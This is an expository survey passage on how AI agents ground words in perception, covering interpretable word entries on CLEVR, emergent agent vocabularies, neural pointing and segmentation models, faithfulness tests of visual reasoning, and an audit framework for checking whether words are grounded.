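Nevens and colleagues tested the learner with two kinds of readings. For the simulated readings, they used hand-written rules to convert CLEVR's annotations into numbers. A red object received the red value used to draw it, plus or minus up to 2, and a sphere always received one side and no corners. For the other readings, a neural network outlined each object in the image, and a program took 20 measurements from the outlined region, including its width, average hue and share of bright pixels.

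| What the tutor may say | Simulated readings | Readings from images |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 91% |
| Up to four words | 97% | 83% |

The percentages are the share of games in which the learner pointed to the topic. With 3 to 10 objects in view, guessing would succeed in 10% to 33% of games. With one word per game, the learner reached its final level after about 500 games, an average of 26 games per word. It acquired all 19 words in both conditions.

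The 100% result is weak evidence that an agent can ground words in what it senses, because the simulated readings never passed through a sensor. The values for different colours or sizes don't overlap, so the learner only has to recover distinctions already in the annotations. The 91% result is more informative, but it relies on an outlining network that other researchers had already trained on a separate set of CLEVR images, and Nevens and colleagues knew of no separate test of how accurately the network detects objects. The tutor also makes the task easier by choosing only objects that one word can identify.

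To test whether the learner relies on accidental combinations, Nevens and colleagues used a version of CLEVR in which cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. After training, they stopped the learning and swapped the two sets of colours. Success did not fall with simulated readings and fell only slightly with readings from images, provided the learner had played about 500 games before the swap. The entries for the colours used for cubes in training sometimes included the ratio of width to height, but with very low certainty, which is consistent with this result.

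The learner's world also grew in five stages. It first contained large rubber cubes in four colours. Later stages added small objects, other shapes, metal and four more colours. Success dropped briefly at each change, then recovered without retraining from scratch.

In tests with several words, such as "green cube", the learner merges the words' entries and keeps the more certain version of any channel they share. This differs from multiplying the scores of separate classifiers, but it doesn't solve the problem of the small elephant. The merged entry would take its typical size from whichever word was more certain about size, and neither word alone gives the right size. CLEVR has no such phrases. The tutor used one word for 63% of the objects, two for 36% and three for 1%.

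The tutor can also be a person. In the demonstration *interactive learning of grounded concepts*, people taught words in this way to Nao, a small humanoid robot.

### What a reader learns from the entries

With simulated readings, the entry for "sphere" has high certainty for two channels, the number of corners (0) and the number of sides (1). With readings from images, the main channels are the ratio of width to height, the share of the bounding box that the object fills, and the distance between its outline and the smallest circle around it. A person can check some of these values. For example, a sphere typically fills 0.82 of its bounding box, and a perfect circle would fill 0.79. The distance from the circle is harder to interpret, because its typical value is 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one might expect a round object to be close to 0. This value is meaningful only when compared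 with the 0.94 for cubes and cylinders.

The designers included the shares of bright and dark pixels to help identify "metal", because metal objects in CLEVR are shiny. The learner instead used the brightness channels, and above all how much brightness varies across the surface. That variation is about twice as large for metal as for rubber, presumably because of highlights and reflections. A reader can predict from this entry that the agent would probably mistake a glossy plastic ball for metal.

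The entry for "red" is seriously flawed because it omits hue. For six of the other seven colours, the learner gave the average hue a certainty of 1, and the exception, grey, has no particular hue. The only channel with full certainty for "red" is horizontal position, with a typical value near the middle of the image, so the learner would favour objects near the middle, whatever their colour. A likely reason for the omission is that hue is an angle on a colour wheel and red lies where 360 degrees meets 0. Two nearly identical reds can have hues of 2 and 358 degrees, whose mean is 180, which is cyan. Anyone can find the fault by reading the entry, but not from the overall success rate of 91%, since "red" is only one of 19 words.

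Nevens and colleagues discuss a similar problem with "left", which in their experiment means the left half of the image. They assume that each channel's readings follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve, although a statistical test rejected this for every channel. Most objects in the left half have a horizontal position of around 170 on a scale from 0 to 480, so 170 becomes the ideal value in the word's entry. An object at the far left edge should be a better example of "left", but it gets a lower score.

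In one learned entry for "left", the mean position is 169 and the standard deviation is about 44.5. An object at position 20 is 3.3 standard deviations from the mean and has a similarity of −0.67. An object at position 250, in the right half, has a similarity of 0.09. If these were the only two objects, the learner would respond to "left" by pointing to the wrong one. Nevens and colleagues expect few such errors in CLEVR because objects rarely lie near the edge. The entry is readable and its numbers are correct averages, but a mean and a spread can't represent the rule that objects further left fit the word better.

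### Agents that invent their own words

The tutor supplied the 19 words from English. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024) removed the tutor in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*. Ten agents start without any words and play in pairs, sometimes as speaker and sometimes as listener. If the speaker has no word that distinguishes the topic, it invents one and stores the topic's readings under it. A listener that doesn't know the word stores it with its own readings of the topic.

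Each word also has a score for how well it has worked. After a successful game, both players raise the word's score and lower the scores of other words that would have fitted. After a failure, they lower the word's score. The average vocabulary grew to about 90 words, then shrank to about 50 as rival words for similar things fell out of use. The agents also divide an entry's total by the sum of its certainties rather than by the number of channels, so cluttered entries are no longer at a disadvantage.

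After a million games, the agents succeeded in 99.65% of test games using readings from CLEVR images, compared with 91% for the learner with a tutor. The agents had played far more games than the learner, and they could draw distinctions that suited their channels instead of having to reproduce English ones. In 94% of the test games, the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker.

Because the agents' words aren't English, a reader has to work out what each entry is about. One agent's entry for "demoxu" has three relevant channels, all measures of size. A typical demoxu covers 1,344 pixels, fills most of a bounding box of 1,574 pixels and takes up just under 1% of the image. Botoko Ekila and colleagues found that 73% of the agent's uses of the word referred to small spheres. A reader could not have learned this from the entry alone, because it has no channel for shape as such.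 The word "zapose", used by agents trained on chemical measurements of wine, was easier to interpret. It depends only on residual sugar, with a typical value of 12.34 grams per litre, so it means something like "medium sweet".

Each agent has its own entries, which can differ from another agent's. When each agent had a random 10 of the 20 channels, pairs still succeeded in 86% of games, but the listener would have used the same word in only 59%. One agent's entry for a word is then a poor guide to what the word means to its partner, even if the two usually understand each other.

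### From word entries to readable programs

A list of words does not answer a question. De Vos, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Construction grammar and procedural semantics for human-interpretable grounded language processing*, combined the entries with *procedural semantics*, an approach that treats the meaning of a sentence as a program the agent can run. For "What color is the small sphere?", the program has five steps:

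1. Find all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep the spheres.
3. Keep the small ones.
4. Check that exactly one object is left.
5. Report its colour.

De Vos and colleagues build all their programs from 15 operations of this kind, which also include counting and comparing. A hand-written grammar translates the question into a program. Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls (2019) wrote this grammar for CLEVR in *Computational Construction Grammar for Visual Question Answering*. It has 170 rules, each of which pairs a form with a meaning. Botoko Ekila, Verheyen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions All the Way Up*, had an agent learn such a grammar from its sensory experience, without giving it a vocabulary or categories, and used the grammar to answer questions about a synthetic world.

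The program uses the word entries when it keeps the spheres or reports a colour. For these steps, De Vos and colleagues group the words into colours, shapes, materials, sizes and positions. The agent then calls an object blue if the object is closer to the entry for "blue" than to the entry for any other colour. For "left of the red cube", the program moves the neutral point of the entry for "left" from the middle of the image to the cube's position.

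With ten separately learned sets of entries, the system answered an average of 96% of about 150,000 questions correctly, with scores ranging from 95% to 98%. Most other systems for CLEVR perform similarly. However, the published examples use channels such as the number of sides, which exist only in the simulated readings. The result therefore probably reflects how well the grammar and the entries work together more than how well the agent handles images.

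When the system fails, a person can trace the error. For example, it gave no answer to "What color is the thing in front of the large cube?" The record of the run showed that the grammar had produced a suitable program, but the step for "in front of" had returned two objects instead of one, so the check for a single object failed. De Vos and colleagues contrast this with neural networks, which often give a wrong answer with great confidence. However, the system withholds an answer only when an error makes a later step impossible. If the agent mistook a purple sphere for a blue one, the program would finish and report "blue", though a person could still find the mistake by comparing the sphere's readings with the entries for "purple" and "blue".

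### The price of readable channels

Nevens and colleagues describe the learned vocabulary as completely transparent. This is true of the entries and the matching rule, which a person can work through with a calculator, but not of the network that outlines the objects. If the network merges two adjacent cubes, the agent may call the result "large", and a person could not find the cause of the error by reading the entry for "large".

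The name of a channel can also mislead. In De Vos and colleagues' example, the typical roughness of "metal" is 7.88, while the two rubber objects in the scene have values of 0.68 and 3.33. Metal is therefore rated rougher than rubber, although it is the shiny material in CLEVR. The agent uses both words correctly, but the researchers' rule assigns high "roughness" to metal, so a reader who trusted the channel's name might conclude that the agent had confused the two words.

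People also decided in advance what the agent could measure. None of the 20 channels records the direction of a pattern, for example, so the agent could not learn to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. Nevens and colleagues accept that this can be seen as a limitation but argue that it "cannot be lifted without losing interpretability". De Vos and colleagues add that the entries are unlikely to scale far beyond scenes of geometric figures. They suggest describing the values on each channel more flexibly, though this might require more training examples.

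One of the experiments without a tutor supports the view that readability depends on the channels. Botoko Ekila and colleagues also trained their agents on records of card payments, each described by 28 numbers that a statistical procedure computed from the original data. The agents succeeded in 99.67% of games. Like the entry for "zapose", their entry for "bogezi" has a single relevant channel with a narrow range. But that channel is the second number in the computed list, so a reader can't tell what kind of payment "bogezi" refers to.

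Members of the same research group have since dropped named channels in some of their work. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entries with small neural networks that learn their own numerical codes for images and words. The agents still choose words by how well those words distinguish the topic, but they can now play with photographs, including celebrities' faces, without anyone defining channels. With ten faces in view, a population of ten agents succeeded in 97% of games.

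Toquebiau and colleagues had to work out what the invented words meant from how the agents used them. They recorded 100,000 games with new faces and compared the words with attributes that people had assigned to the photographs. One word was associated with attributes including smiling, young and blond, and another with grey-haired men. The words corresponded to groups of correlated attributes rather than single ones. This method can only find labelled attributes, and it can't establish whether an agent responds to the hair, the smile or something else that tends to accompany them. An entry with named channels would list the features the word depends on.

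Some designs fall between these two. In preliminary work in *AI in Evolang Abstracts*, Gillain, Beuls and Van Eecke give each word its own small network. An agent can add a word without changing the others, as with separate classifiers, but a person can't read the network as a list of features. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) challenges Nevens and colleagues' view more directly, since it learns its concepts from unlabelled images and still lets people inspect and revise them. But a person has to work out what such a concept represents after the agent has learned it, while Nevens and colleagues' channels have fixed definitions from the start.

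## How do neural agents tie a word to part of an image?

Many neural networks that learn their own features from pixels indicate where in an image a word applies by marking a point, drawing a box or outlining a region. Anyone can compare this output with the image without knowing how the network works. A person can't read the word's meaning directly from the network, because the network doesn't represent it as a list of named measurements.

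### One detector for commands and answers

The agent in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2018) learns language in a simulated maze seen from above. Each map is a 7 by 7 grid with up to 5 objects and 15 wall blocks. A programmed teacher gives commands such as "Please go to the apple" and asks questions along the way, such as what colour the object in the northeast is. The agent starts with no knowledge of the language. It earns a reward for reaching the right square and loses points for hitting walls, stepping on the wrong objects and taking time. During training, the teacher also supplies the correct one-word answer to each question.

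A network turns the agent's view into 169 locations, each described by 512 numbers. Every word also has 512 numbers. To score a location for a word, the agent multiplies the word's numbers by the location's and adds up the products. A logistic classifier combines weights and features in the same way, but the agent does this at every location and learns the features together with the words. It then rescales the scores to add up to one, which gives a *detection map* for the word.

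In this invented example there are only three numbers per location, and those for "apple" are 2, 1 and −1.

| Location | First number | Second number | Third number | Score for "apple" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| Cherry | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.04 |

Some commands require more than one map. If the teacher names the square north of the apple as the destination, the agent has to combine "north" with "apple". A component called the interpreter picks out the important words in up to three steps. The map for "apple" peaks at the apple. The agent is always at the centre of its view, and the map for "north" peaks just above that centre. The interpreter uses the second map as an offset and moves the peak from the apple to the square above it.

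The agent combines the detection map with a map of walls and other obstacles, and another network converts the two maps into a move left, right, up or down. The words of the command affect the move only through the detection map, so two commands that produce the same detection map in the same scene lead to the same move, even if their wording differs. In several earlier designs, a network compressed the whole sentence into one list of numbers and mixed it with the image, so a person could not tell what any single word contributed.

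To answer a question, the agent uses the same detection function in reverse. It determines a location from the question, scores every word in its vocabulary at that location, and answers with the highest-scoring word. An object has both a name and a colour, so the agent also uses the question to compute a mask that weights some of the 512 numbers more than others. For a question about colour, the mask should lead it to answer "red" rather than "watermelon".

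The agent uses the same list of numbers for a word in a command as in an answer, so if the teacher has used "watermelon" only as an answer, the agent can still compute a detection map for it the first time it appears in a command. Yu and colleagues tested this by keeping half of the object words out of all commands and questions during training. In a separate test, they kept out half of the possible word pairs, such as "east" with "avocado".

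| Sentences in the test | Reached the target | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| With new pairs of words | 84.3% | 97.8% |
| With words known only as answers | 85.2% | 97.7% |

Yu and colleagues compared the agent with two versions that replaced the interpreter with another method. Both did only slightly worse than the agent on ordinary sentences, and they handled new pairs of words much better than new words. When the researchers held out just one object word in eight, the two versions' navigation success fell by up to 80% and their accuracy on questions by up to 35%. The agent with the interpreter still reached the target 60% of the time when nine out of ten object words had not appeared in commands before.

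One of the weaker versions did surprisingly well on commands that used new words and told it to go between two objects. Yu and colleagues found that it looked for any pair of objects with a gap between them, without needing to recognise either one. They noticed this only because its results on these commands didn't fit its other results.

### Readable programs, unreadable vectors

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a system of the same name that answers questions about CLEVR images. It also separates finding things from using them. Like De Vos and colleagues' system, it turns a question into a program. For "How many cubes are behind the sphere?", the program finds the sphere, finds the objects behind it, keeps the cubes and counts them. But the program is generated by a neural network, which learns to do this from images paired with questions and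 answers, without a hand-written grammar or example programs.

The learner's concepts are vectors, which are lists of numbers. One network draws a box around each object and another turns the contents into a vector. A further set of networks, one for each attribute, extracts a colour vector, a shape vector and so on from the object's vector. To decide whether an object is a cube, the learner compares its shape vector with a learned vector for "cube":

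p(cube) = σ((cos(object's shape vector, vector for "cube") − γ) ÷ τ)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The constants γ and τ shift and scale it, and σ is the function that turns a logistic classifier's total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, with γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, a cosine of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95 and a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.27. Because each step of the program passes on a probability for every object, the final answer depends smoothly on the vectors, and training can adjust them whenever the answer is wrong.

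Training began with simple questions about at most three objects and moved on to longer ones. The learner answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly, which was among the best results in 2019. It needed only about 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the training set, while rival networks trained on that many images scored between 51% and 68%. It had some help, because the network that draws the boxes had trained on 4,000 similar images with the boxes marked. After training without purple objects, the learner needed 100 images with purple objects to reach 93.9% on questions about scenes containing them, although its question parser had already trained on all of CLEVR. On photographs, it only matched fairly simple networks.

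A person can follow the program because each step has a name and a result. If the learner counts three cubes where there are two, the record of the run shows which object it wrongly kept. It doesn't show why, because the vectors for "cube" and for the object's shape are lists of numbers with no assigned meanings.

Naming an attribute in a program does not ensure that the learner ties the name to the right visual property. Mao and colleagues tested a learner on the version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders have different sets of colours. When it learned its concepts directly from these images, it classified shapes by their colour and did poorly once the colours were swapped. When it used attribute networks that had been trained beforehand and then kept fixed, it scored 98.9% after the swap, although the program's step for selecting cubes would be the same in both cases.

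### Points, boxes and masks

Recent models respond to a far larger vocabulary and work on photographs of almost anything. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and returns a mask for every matching object. A *mask* is the set of pixels that belong to an object. The model's training data included about 4 million different phrases.

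SAM 3 separately predicts whether an image contains what a phrase describes and where it is. One part of the network gives a single presence score for the whole image. Another proposes masks and scores how well each one matches the phrase. The model multiplies the two scores and keeps a mask if the product is at least 0.5. For example, a mask with a match score of 0.9 in an image with a presence score of 0.3 would get 0.27, so the model would not return it.

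The main measure on Meta's own benchmark also multiplies two scores, one for the quality of the masks and one for judging whether the object is present. SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with an estimated 72.8 for people and 24.6 for the best earlier system. People don't reach 100 partly because they disagree about what phrases cover. Carion and colleagues give the examples of "mouse", which may be an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. For this test, they collected annotations from three people for each phrase and compared the model's output with the annotation that fitted best. The benchmark can therefore accept more than one reading of a phrase, and an auditor who used one fixed standard could get a different score.

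A model may connect a phrase to the right part of an image even when it returns no mask for that phrase. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) gave SAM 3 photographs that all contained transparent objects. It detected something for "glass" in 93% of them, but for "see-through object" in only 1%. They then read a map of each phrase from inside the network, before the presence score was applied. The map's overlap with the correct region (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered) was 0.88 for "glass" and 0.84 for "see-through object", so the network had located nearly the same region for both. Wu and colleagues also cite a test with the opposite result, in which SAM 3 and other models often returned accurate masks for misleading phrases on edited images.

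Other models output points. *PointRL* (2026) notes that a point can serve as a mouse click, a target for a robot's gripper or a prompt for a program that outlines the object. A box also gives the object's size, but its centre can miss the object. In *PinGround* (2026), box centres were reliable points for compact objects, but for chairs and dining tables they often fell on the background or something else.

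*MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the Allen Institute for AI that points in three steps. It picks a patch of the image 28 pixels wide, then a quarter of that patch, then one of nine positions inside the quarter. To pick the patch, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) from its internal state and scores every patch against it by multiplying and adding, as Yu and colleagues' agent does. That older agent always uses the same vector for "apple", whereas MolmoPoint computes a new one from each request and image, so it has no stored entry for "apple" that a person could inspect.

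Point-Bench, a common test of pointing, has five parts, which *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes. "Affordance" asks for an object by its use, such as the one that would open a bottle. "Spatial" concerns positions, "reasoning" requires more complex inferences, "steerability" gives directions relative to a reference point, and "counting" requires a point on every instance. These are percentages from Clark and colleagues:

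| Part of the test | People | MolmoPoint-8B | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance | 92.3 | 85.9 | 69.7 |
| Spatial | 83.6 | 76.9 | 69.7 |
| Reasoning | 87.8 | 77.2 | 60.1 |
| Steerability | 86.3 | 39.0 | 67.5 |
| Counting | 95.6 | 74.5 | 68.5 |
| Average | 89.1 | 70.7 | 67.1 |

In March 2026, MolmoPoint had the best average. In October, *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) reported a new best result among the models it compared. A model's score can vary between tests. Google's technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), gives its model 86.8 for counting, compared with 68.5 in the table. In the protocol for WeVisOne-VL, a point is correct if it falls anywhere inside the object's mask, so a model that locates a mug by its handle would get the same credit as one that locates it by its colour.

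Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models use pointing as part of a robot's planning. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the current version, ER 2, as a high-level planner that leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model. In the example on Google's developer page, *Gemini Robotics ER*, the model returns a label and two coordinates, each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, for each of ten objects on a table. It places "small banana" at 376, 508 and "larger banana" at 287, 609. The output contains no measurement of either banana, so it shows which one the model labels as larger but not how the model compared them.

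Pointing can reveal some mistakes immediately. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) shows a picture of tools in which ER 1.5 pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't there, while ER 1.6 correctly didn't point to one. Google also advises developers to try a common synonym if a term doesn't work, which suggests that these models, like SAM 3, may respond differently to phrases that people use for the same thing.

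### Does the answer depend on the region?

In Yu and colleagues' agent, a command can influence a move only through the detection map. A general vision-language model, by contrast, may draw a box and answer a question without using the box, for example by guessing from the question's wording or from another part of the image.

*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that locating things makes a model's statements easier to check against the image. But it cites research in which training models to locate objects did not make them mention fewer objects that weren't there. *Where To Look?* and similar studies use causal tests to measure which parts of an image matter inside a network. Simpler evidence comes from comparing the regions models indicate with their answers, or from hiding those regions.

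Some models produce pictures or crops of an image as part of their reasoning. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that this visual evidence largely had little effect on their answers, and that it was often insufficient to support the answer and sometimes irrelevant to it. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that all eight models it tested scored higher on accuracy than on a separate measure of visual grounding, by 6.3 to 14.1 points. This is consistent with some correct answers not being based on the right visual evidence, but the two scores measure different things, so the gap is not the share of such answers.

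A model can also perceive something correctly and then disregard it. In an example from *Faithful-MR1* (2026), a model called Vision-SR1 correctly stated that an angle in a geometry diagram was 55 degrees. A few steps later it used 125 degrees for the same angle, and it did not correct the error before giving its answer. Someone who checked only the first statement might have trusted that wrong answer.

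*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that answers can depend on the indicated regions. Hiding the parts of each image that the model attended to most reduced its accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of regions at random reduced it only to 77.7%. For this model and this test, the highlighted regions therefore contained information needed for the answers. But hiding a region removes its colour, shape, texture and everything else at once, so the experiment can't show which of these the model used.

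### Where a word applies and why

Suppose the table-top robot sees a red metal ball among some grey rubber boxes. Someone types "red", and the robot outlines the ball. The outlined region is red, round and shiny, and an agent that had connected "red" with round or shiny things would have outlined the same pixels. The auditor learns where the robot applied the word, but not which property made it do so. A sharper outline wouldn't help, because the colour, the shape and the shine belong to the same object. Other objects are needed to separate the three possibilities:

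| Object | Word tied to colour | Word tied to roundness | Word tied to shine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red metal ball | Outlined | Outlined | Outlined |
| Red rubber box | Outlined | Not outlined | Not outlined |
| Blue rubber ball | Not outlined | Outlined | Not outlined |
| Grey metal box | Not outlined | Not outlined | Outlined |

Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, ran an experiment of this kind, adapted from research on infants. Their agent moved around a simulated room containing two objects and earned a reward for bumping into the one that matched a word. During training, the invented word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent saw no other black objects or pencils. The researchers then gave it the word "dax" and a choice between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork.

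The choice depended on what else the agent had learned. Agents that had also learned eight colour words, with or without eight shape words, preferred the object with the matching colour. Agents that had learned twenty shape words and no colour words preferred the matching shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour had an advantage because it is directly available in the pixels, while an agent has to work out shape. During training, all of these agents could earn their reward by going to the black pencil, and a box around it would have looked the same whether an agent had tied the word to colour or to shape.

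Yu and colleagues' agent computes a mask over its 512 numbers for each question. When they compared the masks for 10,000 questions, the masks for questions about colours were similar to one another, and the same was true for objects and for positions. This suggests that the network had sorted its numbers by attribute to some extent. But the agent uses the mask only to choose an answer, so the masks don't show which property matters when it looks for a word from a command in the image. That search uses all 512 numbers, so nothing in the design prevents the map for "apple" from depending on the colour of the apples in training.

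The readable entries in Nevens and colleagues' experiment show which features a word depends on. Their entry for "red" showed that the word depended mainly on position, even though an outline around a red object near the middle of the image would have looked correct.

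## How is it tested whether a word is really grounded?

Hill and colleagues' experiment with "dax" tested only whether that one word depended on colour or on shape. A claim that an agent's words are grounded raises several other questions, and an agent can do well on some and badly on others. Quigley and Maynard's framework, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, separates these questions. Their audit produces a profile with an entry for each question rather than a single score.

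### What an audit compares

Two steps lead from a word to a meaning that an auditor can check. The *encoder* turns the word into an internal state of the agent, usually a list of numbers. The *readout* turns that state into something comparable with a standard, such as a place, an object or a region of an image:

realised meaning = readout(encoder(word))

The auditor separately declares the intended meaning and a way to measure its distance from the realised meaning. For the table-top robot, the realised meaning of "red mug" might be the region the robot outlines, and the intended meaning the region a person outlined. One possible distance is 1 minus the overlap of the two regions, so a perfect match gives 0 and two separate regions give 1.

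The auditor must also choose which words and phrases to test, which disturbances the agent should withstand, and how large an error is acceptable. Quigley and Maynard want auditors to set the acceptable error before they see the results, and to justify it by the consequences of an error. Checking a word against regions and objects tests only some claims about meaning. An audit can instead examine which conclusions a word supports, or which commitments people take on by using it, and an agent that passes one kind of audit may fail another.

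### A worked example

The agent in Quigley and Maynard's main example moves on a plane of 10 by 10 units and knows six words. RED and BLUE stand for landmarks at (8, 8) and (2, 2), and NORTH, SOUTH, EAST and WEST each stand for a step of one unit. The intended meaning of a two-word command is the sum of its words' meanings, so RED NORTH means (8, 8) + (0, 1) = (8, 9).

The agent learned by trial and error. Its reward increased as it got closer to the right place, with a bonus for coming within 0.5 units, the distance that also counts as success in the audit. Training covered the single words and six of the eight colour-direction combinations, but left out BLUE EAST and RED WEST. The network's only input is the command, so RED means a fixed place to this agent, not a colour. The example therefore illustrates the method but doesn't show that a word can be grounded in what an agent senses.

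The audit begins with *authenticity*, which concerns where each component came from. The auditor records whether the component belongs to the agent or to the measuring equipment and, if it belongs to the agent, whether the agent learned it, someone copied it from another system, or a designer wrote it. An agent meets the weak standard if the components credited to it are its own and operate in the behaviour under test. It meets the strong standard only if it also acquired them through its own learning or evolution. The grid-world agent meets the strong standard because its word vectors, the network that reads the words in order and the final layer that produces coordinates all came from its training. Nevens and colleagues' agent would meet only the weak standard because, although it learned its word entries, it relies on channels that people designed and on an outlining network that others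 had trained.

The next check, *preservation*, is the accuracy of single words:

error = distance(realised meaning, intended meaning)

The agent places RED at (8.034, 7.955), which is 0.056 units from the landmark. Its largest error is 0.098, for WEST. Quigley and Maynard report the largest error here instead of the average, which can hide one bad word among good ones, as it did with "red" for Nevens and colleagues' learner.

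Phrases get the same treatment. All six commands from training have errors below 0.08, and the agent did worse on the two that it had never received:

| Command | In training | Intended place | Agent's place | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED NORTH | Yes | (8, 9) | (7.994, 8.938) | 0.062 |
| BLUE EAST | No | (3, 2) | (2.769, 1.781) | 0.318 |
| RED WEST | No | (7, 8) | (7.518, 8.260) | 0.580 |

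The agent therefore succeeds on seven of the eight commands and misses on RED WEST. To find out why, the auditor compares the agent's phrase with what the agent's own words would give under the declared rule, which here is addition:

deviation = distance(realised meaning of the phrase, sum of the realised meanings of its words)

The agent's RED plus its WEST comes to (6.957, 7.893). That is only 0.115 units from the intended place, so adding the two meanings would have put the agent well within the success radius. The place it actually chose is 0.670 units from that sum, whereas for trained commands the distance is never more than 0.062. The two words are accurate enough, and the error comes from how the agent combines them, so retraining WEST would be the wrong repair. Quigley and Maynard suggest training the agent on more combinations or building addition into the network, but they have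 tried neither. Another possible explanation, they say, is that the agent memorised the trained commands, and this needs its own test.

The *compositionality* check uses this deviation and the success rate on withheld phrases. That rate is 0.50 here, but it comes from only two commands and one training run, and it depends heavily on the permitted error. The agent would pass both commands with a radius of 0.6 and fail both with 0.1.

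An auditor needs both the success rate and the deviation from addition, because an agent can succeed on new commands without adding up their words as it does in familiar ones. A second version of the agent, which learned from the correct coordinates instead of rewards, succeeded on both withheld commands, with errors of 0.458 and 0.337. But its deviations from addition on these commands were 0.458 and 0.334, compared with at most 0.057 on the trained ones.

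### Use, history and robustness

Accurate answers do not show which part of the agent produces them. The auditor therefore disables a part and measures the loss:

causal effect = success rate with the part on − success rate with the part off

Quigley and Maynard disabled the step in which the network takes in the second word. RED NORTH then led to (8.034, 7.955), exactly where RED leads alone. All seven commands that had succeeded now failed, so the success rate fell from 0.875 to 0, far more than the threshold of 0.10 that they had set in advance. This was almost certain to happen, because every target is one unit from its landmark and the agent may miss by only half a unit. The result confirms that the agent relies on the second word, but it doesn't show how the network represents direction, because disabling the step also disrupts anything else the network does at that point.

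An auditor testing a robot would have to separate the word from incidental cues before measuring the effect, for instance by varying the height of red objects independently of their colour. Quigley and Maynard declared no such cues for the grid world.

This check, *etiological faithfulness*, also has a historical half, which is whether training kept the part because it contributed to success. That matters to philosophers who hold that what an internal state means depends on what it was selected for. Evidence from the trained agent cannot settle this, because a part can be useful now as a by-product of something else, and disabling a part that was kept for its usefulness may have no visible effect if another part takes over. In the grid world, the agent was rewarded for being close to the target as well as for success, so training may have kept the second step only because it brought the agent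 nearer to the target. Retraining the agent with a reward that does not depend on direction would be one control, but Quigley and Maynard have not done this. They list the historical half as *uncertified*, meaning that the evidence supports neither a pass nor a failure. They add that one would first have to argue that gradual adjustment of weights counts as selection.

To test *robustness*, the auditor disturbs the agent and records how far a meaning moves in the worst case. Quigley and Maynard could calculate this exactly for the grid-world agent because its last layer is linear. A disturbance of size 0.5 to the internal state can move the chosen place by up to 0.840 units, which is more than the success radius. 256 random disturbances of the same size moved it by only 0.095 units on average. Most random changes hardly affect the output because the internal state has 64 numbers and the output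 has only two. An auditor who tried only random changes would therefore underestimate the worst case almost ninefold. These disturbances were applied to the numbers inside the network, and no one has shown that an altered command could produce the worst case.

In this example, Quigley and Maynard set acceptance limits only for the causal effect, so most of the figures describe the agent but don't determine whether it passes.

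### When the auditor supplies the readout

The grid-world agent produces coordinates, but many networks produce nothing that an auditor can compare directly with an intended meaning, so the auditor has to build a readout. Quigley and Maynard count the readout as part of the instrument, because a good result may come from the readout rather than the agent.

Their second audit shows the difference. It tested word2vec, an older program that learned a list of 300 numbers for each word from news articles. The program has no procedure for phrases, so the auditors added the adjective's list to the noun's. They then checked whether replacing the adjective with a synonym left the phrase closest to the original, an antonym next closest and an unrelated word furthest away. The order was right for 41% of the phrases set aside for testing. This figure reflects both word2vec's lists and the auditors' rule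 for combining them.

When Quigley and Maynard shuffled the program's lists among the words, agreement with people's judgements about which words are related fell from 78.7% to 49.5%, roughly the level of guessing. The learned pairing therefore contributes to that agreement.

Researchers who study neural networks often use a *probing classifier*, or probe. To look for "red", they show a network many images, record its internal numbers and train a small classifier to tell from those numbers whether an image contains something red. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the *concept activation vector* in 2018. It comes from this kind of classifier and is the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates examples of a concept from other examples.

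Such a probe can have the same formula as a word in the words-as-classifiers model. But Schlangen and colleagues' program uses its classifier for "mug" to choose a region, so the classifier is part of the agent. An auditor's probe has no influence on what the network does. If the probe finds "red", the auditor knows that the internal numbers contain information about red things, but so do the camera's pixels before any agent has processed them.

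*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence that probes detect what a network encodes, but not necessarily what it uses. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotions, because the researchers had checked many places without correcting for chance matches.

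A probe, which is a classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A probe still did better than guessing at whether a sentence was positive or negative. Random weights scramble the input but do not erase it, so the probe can recover some of the original differences between sentences.

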